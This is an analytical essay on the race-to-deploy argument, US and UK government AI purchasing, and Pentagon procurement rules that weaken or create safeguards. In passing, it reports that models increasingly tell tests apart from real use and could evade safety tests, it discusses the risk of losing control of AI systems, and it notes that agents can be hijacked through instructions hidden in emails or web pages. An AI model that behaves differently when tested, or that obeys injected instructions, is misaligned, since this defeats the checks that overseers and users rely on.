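# Government demand for AI and the race-to-deploy argument: do state purchasing and national competitiveness justify weaker safeguards?

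## The argument and what it assumes

The race-to-deploy argument is that a state must adopt artificial intelligence quickly, and weaken any safeguards that slow adoption, because a rival state will otherwise gain a dangerous lead. Its best-known form concerns the United States and China. Politicians, military officials and AI companies use it to support large, fast government purchases of AI and light regulation of the companies that build it.

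Both President Biden's officials and President Trump have reasoned this way. Axios reporters, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), recalled that Biden's officials privately judged every risk by whether it might let China win the AI race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

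### Frontier models and the safeguards around them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise documents and answer questions about chemistry. Frontier labs are the companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold of model size or computing power, so a model can stop being a frontier model when more capable ones are released.

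Few organisations can afford to develop frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI's abilities and risks prepared with help from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Of the notable models of 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. A government that wants a frontier model therefore usually buys it from one of a few companies.

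A safeguard is any check meant to prevent harm from an AI system: testing before release, limits on use, monitoring, human oversight, outside audits or a legal duty.

- **With the developer.** A lab can test a model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse some requests and watch for misuse after release. In 2025, by the count of Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated a document setting out how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Most such measures are still voluntary.
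- **With the government buyer.** A ministry can run its own tests, write conditions into the contract and keep a person in charge of consequential decisions.
- **In law.** A legislature can require tests, audits or incident reports whether or not the lab and the buyer want them. A few jurisdictions have begun to do so.

These layers back each other up, which makes it easy to misjudge the danger of removing any one of them. If, to use invented numbers, three independent layers each missed one dangerous fault in ten, together they would miss one in a thousand. With one layer removed they would miss one in a hundred, and with two removed, one in ten, so the second cut would do ten times the damage of the first. A lab, a procurement office and a legislature could each make a cut that looks small because the other two layers are in place, and all be wrong. Real layers are also less independent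 than those in the example. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and a model that does so could evade both the lab's tests and the ministry's.

In a race dynamic, each competitor lowers its safeguards because it fears that others will get ahead. A company that delays a release for more testing, for example, may lose customers to a less cautious one. Bengio and colleagues see a similar trade-off for countries, particularly where a government believes that others are not taking comparable precautions. Even two careful states can end up in a race dynamic if each thinks the other is reckless.

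### Five premises

Written out in full, the race-to-deploy argument has five premises:

1. A rival state is deploying AI fast.
2. Lagging behind that rival would cause serious loss.
3. Large state purchases of AI prevent the lag.
4. Safeguards slow deployment enough to matter.
5. The risk added by weakening safeguards is smaller than the risk of lagging.

The conclusion is that the state should buy and deploy quickly, and weaken the safeguards that stand in the way.

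*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines a closely related argument, that a state should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every kind of cognitive work. The paper identifies four assumptions behind that argument: AGI is feasible soon; whoever alone controls it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate everyone else; a nation's security depends on who controls it; and some other state is racing or will race. The race-to-deploy argument doesn't have to assume AGI, since it can be about drones, logistics and intelligence analysis, but it adds claims about what government purchases achieve and what a state gives up by keeping safeguards.

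Whether a rival is moving fast depends on its goal. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because in public it neither talks nor behaves as if it were. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* locates the actual race to AGI among companies based mostly in the United States. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report a counterexample cited by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank: the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The first premise does not depend on this dispute, because China could have no interest in superintelligence and still put ordinary AI into its army and factories faster than the United States does.

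How much a state loses by lagging depends heavily on how far behind it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The lagging state can also steal a leading model or train its own on the leader's outputs. If this is right, the danger of falling far behind cannot justify a policy whose only benefit is to save a few weeks. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and each advance hastens the next, would weaken this objection, because a lead of a few weeks could then grow into a large one.

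Most writing on AI races is about who develops the best model, whereas the premise about purchases concerns the use of existing models. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect successful adoption of AI to be "a determining factor in national strength". Buying AI does not ensure successful adoption, because a ministry can own licences that nobody uses well.

A safeguard slows deployment only when other work has to wait for it. If a ministry needs three months to clear a model for its classified network, and a three-week safety test can run at the same time, dropping the test saves no time.

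The last premise is the one most often asserted without support. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told its staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system acts as its makers and users intend. The strategy gave no estimate of either risk.

### Buying more, restricting less

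The argument comes in a purchasing version and a regulatory version, and people often defend one with evidence for the other.

The purchasing version of the argument is that government should buy more AI, sooner. It rests on the claims that a rival is moving fast, that lagging behind would be harmful, and that government purchases prevent that lag. The regulatory version is that government should not restrict AI developers. It shares the first two claims and adds two more, that safeguards cause real delay and that weakening them is the lesser risk. A government could follow the regulatory version without buying any AI.

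So the purchasing version of the argument can be true while every safeguard stays in place. A defence ministry could triple its AI budget, sign contracts six months earlier and hire enough testers to examine each model as thoroughly as before. This is usually possible because much of the delay in government purchasing has causes other than testing. The Department of War's own list of "blockers" includes contracting and hiring as well as testing.

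Hendrycks and colleagues, who include former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, hold this combination of views and care about national power. They want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and bring AI carefully into military command, but they also want legal limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. They describe a "hands-off" strategy whose supporters oppose any requirement on AI companies, even tests for weapons-related abilities, on the ground that it would let China win. They conclude that, from a national security perspective, this is "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy".

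The two versions sometimes overlap. When a safeguard delays a useful system, someone has to decide whether deploying it sooner is worth the danger.

### A test for weakening a safeguard

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the decision involves one risk on each side. Weakening a safeguard pays only if

**q × L > r × A**

Here q is the reduction in the chance of a harmful lag, and L is the loss from such a lag. The added chance of a serious failure is r, and A is the loss from that failure. L and A have to be in the same units, whether money, lives or some broader measure of national harm.

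In an invented example, weakening a test cuts the chance of a harmful lag behind a rival by 2 percentage points but raises the chance of a serious failure by 1 point. If the lag would do 100 units of harm and the failure 300, weakening the test prevents 2 units of expected harm and adds 3, so the safeguard should stay. If the failure would do only 150 units of harm, weakening the test adds 1.5 units and is the better choice, even though nothing about the rival has changed.

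Rearranging the inequality shows that weakening safeguards is worthwhile only if r, the added chance of failure, is below the break-even value of q × L ÷ A.

| Invented case | q × L | r × A | Break-even r | Does weakening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 2%, L = 100, r = 1%, A = 300 | 2 | 3 | 0.67% | No |
| Same, but A = 150 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33% | Yes |
| A = 150, and another route gives 1.5 of the 2 points | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33% | No |

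Advocates of speed most easily miss the point in the last row, that q should compare weakening the safeguard with the best other way of gaining speed, such as more testers, earlier contracts or tests that run in parallel. If those get the state three quarters of the benefit with the safeguard intact, only the remaining half a point counts in favour of weakening it. Any extra money the other route costs also belongs on the left-hand side, but in this example it would change the answer only if it exceeded 1 unit, a hundredth of the whole loss from lagging.

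Likewise, r covers only the danger that the state's own decision adds. If a rival's careless system would cause the same disaster anyway, restraint at home prevents less. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, in which two equal competitors face ruin that is equally likely and equally bad whoever leads. The ruin term then cancels out of the equation, so even an enormous disaster deters neither of them from deploying. This result does not apply to a state that can lower the chance of disaster by keeping its own safeguard, so A still counts in that state's decision.

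Roussel and colleagues apply a similar test in a model where two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and the harm from losing control is a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. Above certain thresholds, a purely self-interested state does better to pause. They put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. That figure is for a whole race and is far too high for one safeguard, but it illustrates the inequality at large stakes. With r at 15%, even a policy that turned certain defeat into certain victory would be worthwhile only if catastrophe were less than about 6.7 times as bad as defeat. If the policy raised the chance of victory by 30 percentage points, catastrophe would have to be less than twice as bad.

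No one can be very sure about r, the part of the danger that a particular safeguard would have removed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) collects estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which run from medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of researchers, through 25% from one forecasting group, to 75% for development at full speed. These estimates rest on different conditions and time spans, and none of them is an estimate of r. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well current practices reduce risk in the real world. This uncertainty does little to help either side, because while a safeguard is in place, outsiders can't tell whether it is preventing a disaster or has an r of zero and only causes delay.

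The inequality therefore seldom yields a number that anyone should trust. I find no use for it as a calculator.

It is useful because it shows which quantities an advocate has to defend, and for which system. The value of A differs greatly between a chatbot that gives wrong answers about parking permits and a model that helps choose military targets, but a single national policy on "speed" covers both.

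### Each side at its strongest

The case for speed begins with L, the claim that a state without advanced AI cannot defend itself or its values. If AI comes to do most work, including research and weapons design, an authoritarian state that gets far enough ahead could impose its rule on everyone else and keep it. The losing side's safeguards would protect nobody, because the winner's systems would be the ones that mattered. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays reportedly found readers in US policy circles, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum).

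Moving fast may even improve safety. Aschenbrenner also argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of that lead for extra safety work at the critical moment, and some alignment research does require studying the most capable models. On this view, a state that holds back alone gives up its lead without reducing the danger. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes a leader who wants to use the lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the current US administration. Another difficulty is that the fear of being overtaken, which justified the race, will still be there when the time comes to slow down.

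The first argument for safeguards is that a race can distort judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who find lagging unacceptable could come to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" of an AI system, a risk they would otherwise refuse. Losing control would also harm the state that caused it. If the rival responds to weaker safeguards by weakening its own, q shrinks towards zero while the danger grows on both sides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that testing loses much of its value in a race, because learning that a system is unsafe achieves little if nobody can stop its release.

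For contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues recall the first atomic test. Germany had already been defeated, and scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. Under the inequality, with q at 2%, an official who applied that limit would be treating loss of control as about 6,700 times as bad as lagging. An official who accepts a 10% risk for the same benefit is treating it as less than a fifth as bad. If that official considered the two outcomes equally bad, accepting the risk would make sense only if weakening the safeguard cut the chance of a harmful lag by more than 10 percentage points beyond what faster contracts or more testers could achieve.

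## How much AI governments buy, and the case for buying more

Buying AI could keep a state from falling harmfully behind in two ways. Government orders might speed up the domestic AI industry, or ministries and armed forces might become more capable by using the AI they buy. Current figures give little support for the first, because state demand (purchases of AI products and services by government bodies, military and civilian) is small compared with private demand. The case for governments using more AI is stronger, and most of it does not require weaker safeguards.

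### What the United States has committed

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They found that the government had legally committed to pay $7.2 billion under these contracts (obligated funds) and could pay up to $91.8 billion if it used every option in them (potential award value).

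The larger number is a ceiling, and the government has so far committed about 8% of it. The previous count in the series, from *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), included 251 new contracts with ceilings of $15 million or $30 million and no money yet obligated. Those ceilings totaled about $4.1 billion, roughly nine-tenths of the potential value in that count.

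| Brookings count | Obligated funds | Potential award value | Defence share of potential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 76% |
| 2024 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 95% |
| 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 98.9% |

Defence accounts for $90.7 billion of the latest ceiling, which leaves about $1.1 billion for all civilian agencies combined. Only 28 of 441 federal agencies had an AI contract.

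Published accounts disagree about the 2024 baseline. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) gives it as $355 million of obligated funds, but that figure is the potential award value from the 2022 count. Larson and colleagues' original report and IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* both give $675 million. This is consistent with the 966% growth, to $7.2 billion, that both Brookings articles of 2026 report. Growth from $355 million would be more than 1,900%.

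The two counts cover different periods, so even the correct percentage is not an annual growth rate. The first covered at least five years of contracts and the latest about two and a half, so the latest total of $7.2 billion works out to a little under $3 billion a year.

The Brookings researchers selected contracts whose descriptions contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This search misses a chatbot bundled into a cloud subscription, and it includes the full value of a contract in which AI plays a small part. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) put AI obligations at $5.6 billion over three fiscal years, with growth of only 6%. The two periods overlap only in part, so much of the jump Brookings found could have come after the years GovWin IQ covered. Still, GovWin IQ found billions in years when the Brookings method found hundreds of millions.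 Some of the jump may come from officials writing "AI" in descriptions of work they used to call something else.

The two methods agree better on the amount than on the growth. GovWin IQ's figure is about $1.9 billion a year, and the latest Brookings count is just under $3 billion. Secret work could add to both. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, consulted a classified list of more than 200 AI activities at the Pentagon for its audit *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

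### Britain

British public bodies awarded AI contracts worth £1.18 billion in 2025 and £1.54 billion in 2026 by October, according to the *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker*, published monthly by the data company Tussell (Piggott, 2026). (The tracker's summary gives £1.59 billion for 2026.) The highest total before 2025 was £1.15 billion in 2021, of which £1 billion was a single supercomputing contract between the Met Office, the national weather service, and Microsoft.

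These totals also depend on definitions. Another Tussell analysis, *Public Sector AI Market Analysis 2026* (Pollard, 2026), counted £699 million for 2025, about 40% less than the tracker's figure for that year. None of the American or British counts covers China, so their rising totals do not show that either country is deploying AI faster than China.

### Too small a customer to set the pace

Denford and colleagues cite a projection of $2.52 trillion for worldwide AI spending in 2026. US federal AI obligations, at just under $3 billion a year, are about 0.1% of that. More than half of the world total pays for infrastructure, so software may be a fairer comparison. Software is 18% of the total, or about $450 billion, and federal obligations are still less than 1% of that.

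The frontier labs' revenue supports the same conclusion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's run rate alone had reached $81 billion by the end of October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026), and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion in November.

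If all the money the federal government obligates for AI in a year went to those two labs, it would make up about 2% of their revenue. The true share is almost certainly lower, because large contractors take much of the money. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. A company with OpenAI's revenue would get less than 0.3% of it from such an agreement, even if the Pentagon paid the full $200 million in one year.

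Government purchases on this scale are also too small to pay for the labs' growth. Anthropic has commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. Private customers and investors have to fund almost all of this spending. Doubling or halting federal purchases would therefore do little to change the pace of frontier development.

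That could change. Federal agencies obligated a record $808 billion under unclassified contracts of every kind in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). AI is less than 0.5% of that. If it reached 5%, the government would spend about $40 billion a year on AI, more than a quarter of the two labs' current combined run rate.

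State demand matters a great deal to some smaller firms. A company that writes targeting software has few customers other than armed forces, and 87% of the firms in the latest Brookings count hold only one or two contracts. So faster military purchasing could well produce more military AI companies without speeding up development of the underlying frontier models.

Supporters of state purchasing also say it gives domestic firms certainty, which helps them invest. Present contracts are badly designed to provide that certainty. Most of the potential value in the Brookings data is in contracts that price each order separately. In *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), Anthropic offers public bodies a 40% discount with no minimum spend, which suits the buyers but guarantees the company no revenue.

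Government spending on AI may also go to foreign companies. Since 2018, US-based suppliers have won £2.28 billion of British public AI contracts, and UK-based suppliers just under £2.2 billion. A country without leading labs that buys AI faster is partly financing another country's industry. Britain's responses include an £80 million scheme for buying research from domestic AI companies.

### The case for adopting sooner

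If government purchases do little to advance frontier AI, the case for them depends on what the state itself gains. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, makes that case, mainly for the civilian side of the US government. It argues that the government is falling further behind the private sector in adopting AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the causes of slow public adoption, such as scarce technical staff and old computer systems, tend to persist. If AI progress speeds up, even a constant delay of, say, two years means an ever larger difference in capability.

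Vaintrob sees three dangers in slow government adoption of AI. Officials might be unable to respond to emergencies that AI causes or accelerates. Companies and well-equipped parts of the government could outgrow democratic oversight, because regulators without AI would be trying to supervise organisations that rely on it. And a government that delays may end up adopting AI all at once after a crisis, with less time for testing and fewer experts to supervise the work.

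The last of these reverses the usual trade-off between speed and safeguards. Vaintrob argues that "gradual adoption is significantly safer than a rapid scale-up", which gives a state that cares about safeguards a reason to start early, but only if it uses the extra time to build expertise and test its systems. Vaintrob also warns that hurried adoption could put unreliable systems into critical roles, give suppliers influence over government, and alarm other countries into a reckless race to automate. Another worry is that government demand would boost investment and leave society less time to prepare, but this looks minor at present levels of spending.

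The gap in access has narrowed since Vaintrob wrote in April 2025. Anthropic reports that use of its Claude models in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in the year to October 2026, and that about 500 federal, state and local bodies now use them. The gap in expertise has persisted. In April 2026, GAO reported that officials at all five agencies it studied had trouble getting access to data scientists, software engineers and similar specialists.

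Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, reaches a similar position from a different political direction. The paper comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, and it treats AI as a race that America must win. Mahmood wants agencies to be more "agile" and "lethal" and praises the administration for repealing AI regulations. But the obstacles the paper describes inside government are mostly ordinary administrative ones:

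- **Pay.** The general federal pay scale stops at $195,200, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000.
- **Budget categories.** The Pentagon must label money as research, procurement or maintenance, known as the "colors of money". AI software involves all three at once, and the mismatch can delay a purchase for months or kill it.
- **Computing.** Agencies lack enough secure computers to run AI on classified material.
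- **Missing security standards.** Some agencies have postponed or dropped AI agents because nobody has told them how to deploy such systems safely.

For the final item, an additional safeguard would speed up adoption rather than slow it. Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page, and officials who know this hesitate to use agents. Mahmood proposes that the government's standards institute publish security guidance, stricter for intelligence and defence than for routine office work.

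Mahmood also wants more money and legal backing for the government's own centres of AI expertise, which evaluate models and watch for coming changes. Vaintrob recommends hiring technical staff and testing AI before deploying it in high-stakes areas. Neither argues that a state must test less to buy more, but both favour wider use of "other transaction agreements", which bypass most federal purchasing rules. GAO has found that these agreements can reduce accountability and transparency, so using them to buy faster may well weaken oversight somewhat.

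The current pattern of spending fits the military half of the argument much better than the civilian half. An army cannot learn to fight with AI from a rival's experience, and some of the Pentagon's purchases, such as software that picks out possible targets in aerial images for people to assess, are plainly useful for defence. But buying targeting software for its army does not make a state better at supervising AI companies. About 99% of potential value is in defence, so a larger budget divided the same way would do little for the regulators and testers Vaintrob has in mind.

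### Two years to a contract

Good evidence supports the complaint that government buys too slowly. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that awarding a contract can take two years, including up to a year for approvals, and that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation. Officials at all five agencies said that traditional purchasing schedules are poorly suited to AI.

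The veterans' officials blamed market research requirements and the approval process. Another difficulty that came up in GAO's interviews was knowing how to test AI. Officials at the standards institute said that well-defined, universal tests do not yet exist.

Haste has also caused problems. The Pentagon first funded Maven, its image-analysis programme, without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as fast as possible. Officials then could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables and had to write performance requirements into later contracts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) met a deadline for a planning tool by using an existing contract, but its terms did not let the agency require testing after the award.

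Waiting can also have some value. A senior federal purchasing official compared today's AI market with the search engine market of the early 2000s, when a buyer could easily have committed to AltaVista just before Google overtook it. But this risk is a better reason for short contracts that are easy to leave than for delay, since an agency that waits for the market to settle may wait for years.

### Buying without benefit

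A purchase reduces a lag only if people use the product and it helps. Some agencies have clearly benefited. Anthropic reports that 34 state developers in Utah used its coding tool in a four-week pilot, and 71% reported saving at least 20 hours, about an eighth of their working time. A federal security team used Anthropic's Mythos model to find and fix a serious flaw in about two days, after human testers had missed it the month before. The supplier chose these examples, so they show what is possible rather than what a typical agency gets.

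GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions in depth, and agencies had retired three of them by February 2026. One was a tool for spotting signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. The department dropped it because it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the cost. It kept no record of the lessons, although it was running other AI projects on suicide prevention. GAO's sample was small and deliberately varied, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

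None of the four agencies whose AI purchases GAO reviewed was systematically recording what it had learned, and officials said each had been left to work out AI purchasing alone. This weakens the claim that governments learn by using AI. If agencies buy more under those conditions, several could spend money on the same mistake.

### The one-dollar chatbot

The fastest expansion of access came through OneGov, a programme of the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency. In August 2025 the GSA agreed deals that let agencies use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for a dollar or less per agency. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders that made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*.

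GSA says the low prices let agencies try new technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. That is a reasonable defense of the two-year contract. The agency also credits its AI deals with $1.4 billion in savings, but that figure deserves less weight because a discount saves money only on things the buyer would otherwise have bought at full price.

Critics see an old sales technique. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement quoted by FedScoop, argues that the real costs arrive later, once staff have built their work around a tool and the agency has lost its bargaining power. If leaving a supplier would cost an agency $2 million in retraining and disruption, that supplier can charge up to $2 million more than an equally good competitor before the agency gains by switching. ProPublica reports that Microsoft earlier gave federal customers free upgrades that proved too cumbersome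 and costly to abandon when the trial ended, a plan that a former Microsoft salesperson called "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined".

The introductory prices have begun to end. In October 2026 OpenAI replaced its one-dollar offer with a 50% discount on metered use. GSA's *Buy SI* page (SI stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI) lists that discount until December 2028 and Anthropic's 40% discount until January 2029. Google still charges $0.47 per agency and xAI $0.42, but those offers end in early 2027. Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that the government's own AI platform, USAi, also started charging agencies in September.

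How badly this will hurt is still unclear. Metered bills rise with use, and GSA warns that they can grow quickly. But agencies have several competing suppliers, the new OpenAI and Anthropic agreements require no minimum spend, and USAi offers models from more than one company. The dependence is more a matter of habit than of traditional technical lock-in to one product, which Tillipman does not claim the deals create. Agencies may come to depend on AI tools in general as much as on any one lab.

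Buying AI carries risks beyond price. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, warns that a breach at one widely used supplier could expose sensitive data from across the government. A supplier and an agency can also end up in a dispute, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in 2026 over limits on military use. Refusing to buy has risks too. In a survey cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals admitted to using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. Tillipman sensibly recommends that agencies settle terms and build the capacity to walk away while they still have leverage.

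Large buyers have bargaining power that small ones lack. The US Army received a proposal for targeting software on its new XM-30 combat vehicles at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. It rejected the offer and looked for cheaper licences. The annual fee for the fleet was roughly equal to the value of all the AI contracts that Britain's public sector awarded in 2023. A poor country could not pay that much, nor could it expect a supplier to lower the price much for a small order. If national safety depended on buying advanced AI quickly, most states could not achieve it by purchasing alone.

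## How purchasing rules lower or raise safeguards

When a government buys AI, officials set terms at several stages that can remove or create safeguards. Suppose an army wants an AI agent to plan its supply convoys. Officials first write a requirement. If they specify only how quickly the agent must produce a plan, testers will later have no standard for how often a plan may send trucks down a closed road. The contract then determines whether the army must follow the supplier's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its model, and whether the army may test the agent, receive incident reports and switch it off.

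Testers try the agent on realistic problems, or skip some to meet a deadline. A senior official then approves the system and accepts the remaining risk. In the US government, that approval usually includes an authorization to operate (ATO), a decision that a system is secure enough for official networks. Once the agent is in use, staff have to watch for mistakes and act on them.

An omission early in this sequence is hard to repair. GAO found that FEMA could not require tests of its planning tool after the award. For *Artificial Intelligence*, its October 2026 audit of the Pentagon, GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases, respondents said that no requirement matched the department's own principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would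 continuously monitor the system's outputs. GAO selected the ten cases, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the 378 AI uses that the department had reported by February 2026.

### The January 2026 memo

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 affects all of these steps. In the six-page memo to the leaders of the Department of War, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

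Hegseth gives no reasons for this ranking, though it is defensible where failures do little harm. A clerk whose chatbot misreads a travel form can correct the mistake, and an old model may make more mistakes than a new one. But the ranking applies to all seven of the memo's showcase projects. One gives AI models to three million military and civilian staff. Another develops agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). A single ranking of the two risks is unlikely to be right for both projects.

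Hegseth then orders the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work, to measure how fast the showcase projects deploy and report the results every month. The unclassified memo does not require the office to count errors or accidents as well. Officials whose superiors track delays but not near misses have a reason to shorten tests, even if nobody tells them to.

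Under the rule, a primary criterion for the department's choice of model must be whether the latest version can be in service within 30 days of public release. A prepared team can run many automated tests in that time, and more if the lab shares the model before release, as some do voluntarily with government testers. The rule's weakness is that it sets a deadline for testing but no standard the model must meet. If testers find a serious fault on day 25, the department still has a reason to deploy on day 30.

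Some of Hegseth's orders would save time without removing a check. Under "ATO reciprocity", one office accepts another's security approval instead of repeating the work. Faster hiring of technical staff could shorten waits for both testing and development. Hegseth also wants modular systems, in which the department can replace one supplier's component with another's. That would strengthen the department's position in any negotiation over safety.

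### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

The memo's "blockers" include testing, certification and authorizations to operate (ATOs). To clear them, Hegseth orders the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can "waive non-statutory requirements".

The board therefore cannot waive anything Congress has put into law. The memo names no statutes, but the Federal Information Security Modernization Act is one example. It obliges agencies to protect their information systems, so the board could simplify the paperwork for an ATO but could not excuse an office from securing its network. Another long-standing law bars major weapons programmes from full production until they have completed operational tests (trials under realistic conditions). One department's memo also cannot set aside the Constitution, a treaty or a presidential order.

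The board can still waive a great deal, because many of the rules written specifically for military AI are the department's own. The defense secretary set out its ethical principles for AI in a 2020 memorandum, and the department wrote its plan for applying them in 2022. The long-standing preference for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons is also the department's own. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that Hegseth's memo omits ethics but does not explicitly rescind that preference, so commanders may interpret it differently or ignore it.

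The law on operational tests covers only programmes above a high cost threshold, and a $200 million agreement for access to a commercial model would normally fall below it. Congress has therefore left the products that frontier labs sell to the Pentagon more exposed to waivers than a new fighter jet would be.

Some waivers would do no harm. Requiring full recertification after every change makes much more sense for an aircraft engine than for software that changes every month. The greater worry is that one official is responsible for going faster, for granting exceptions and for the staff most likely to object to them. The under secretary responsible for the board also receives the monthly reports on speed and, since August 2025, has supervised the CDAO, which houses the department's Responsible AI Division. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers or the reasons for them.

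### "Any lawful use"

An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy prohibits it. In a memo, Hegseth gave the department 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard language of this kind into every contract for AI services. He also ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

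There is a good democratic argument for the clause. Elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights, and a commander cannot rely on software whose maker might object halfway through an operation. The military must still obey the law.

But a lawful use can still be beyond what a model can do. For example, it may be legal but foolish to have a model rank possible targets from poor radar images. Suppliers write usage policies partly to keep customers away from tasks at which their models fail, and they have usually seen more of those failures than any one customer has. A clause that overrides the whole policy removes these technical limits along with the moral and political ones. The department could avoid much of this loss by asking suppliers to disclose known weaknesses for each planned use, but the memo contains no such order.

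*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, written by the law firm Holland & Knight for defence contractors, predicts "tension with common commercial safety guardrails" and suggests that companies may need a separate product for the military. If they build one, the public could still benefit from a lab's usual restrictions while the armed forces used a version without them.

The department has carried out parts of the memo. Within days, Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would be available on Pentagon networks, including classified ones. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed in May to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Anthropic, which had refused to give up its own limits, was not among them. The phrase resembles Hegseth's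 wording, but on its own it could mean either that the contract overrides a supplier's usage policy or only that the military will obey the law.

In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, described the office's new place under the under secretary as a chance "to move much more quickly." It is unclear whether the Barrier Removal Board has waived anything or whether the department finished its standard clause by the July deadline.

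### Three posts filled out of ten

A buyer that sets aside its suppliers' limits needs strong checks of its own. According to GAO's October audit, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts for that work by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April. The working council of officials from across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way, which suggests the office was too small to write the guidance and run the council at the same time.

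Hegseth's memo cannot have caused most of this, because the council had stopped meeting about a year before he issued it and the staffing figure dates from only a few weeks after. The memo did add to the work by requiring every military department, combatant command and defence agency to name at least three more AI projects within 30 days.

Until 2026, Pentagon doctrine held that safeguards speed up AI adoption. Its 2022 plan defined responsible AI as a way to build trust, so that hesitant staff would start using AI sooner. The claim is plausible, since some civilian agencies have delayed using AI agents because they lack security standards. If it is right, the seven empty posts were slowing the military's adoption of AI as well as making it less safe, and filling them would cost almost nothing compared with total defence spending.

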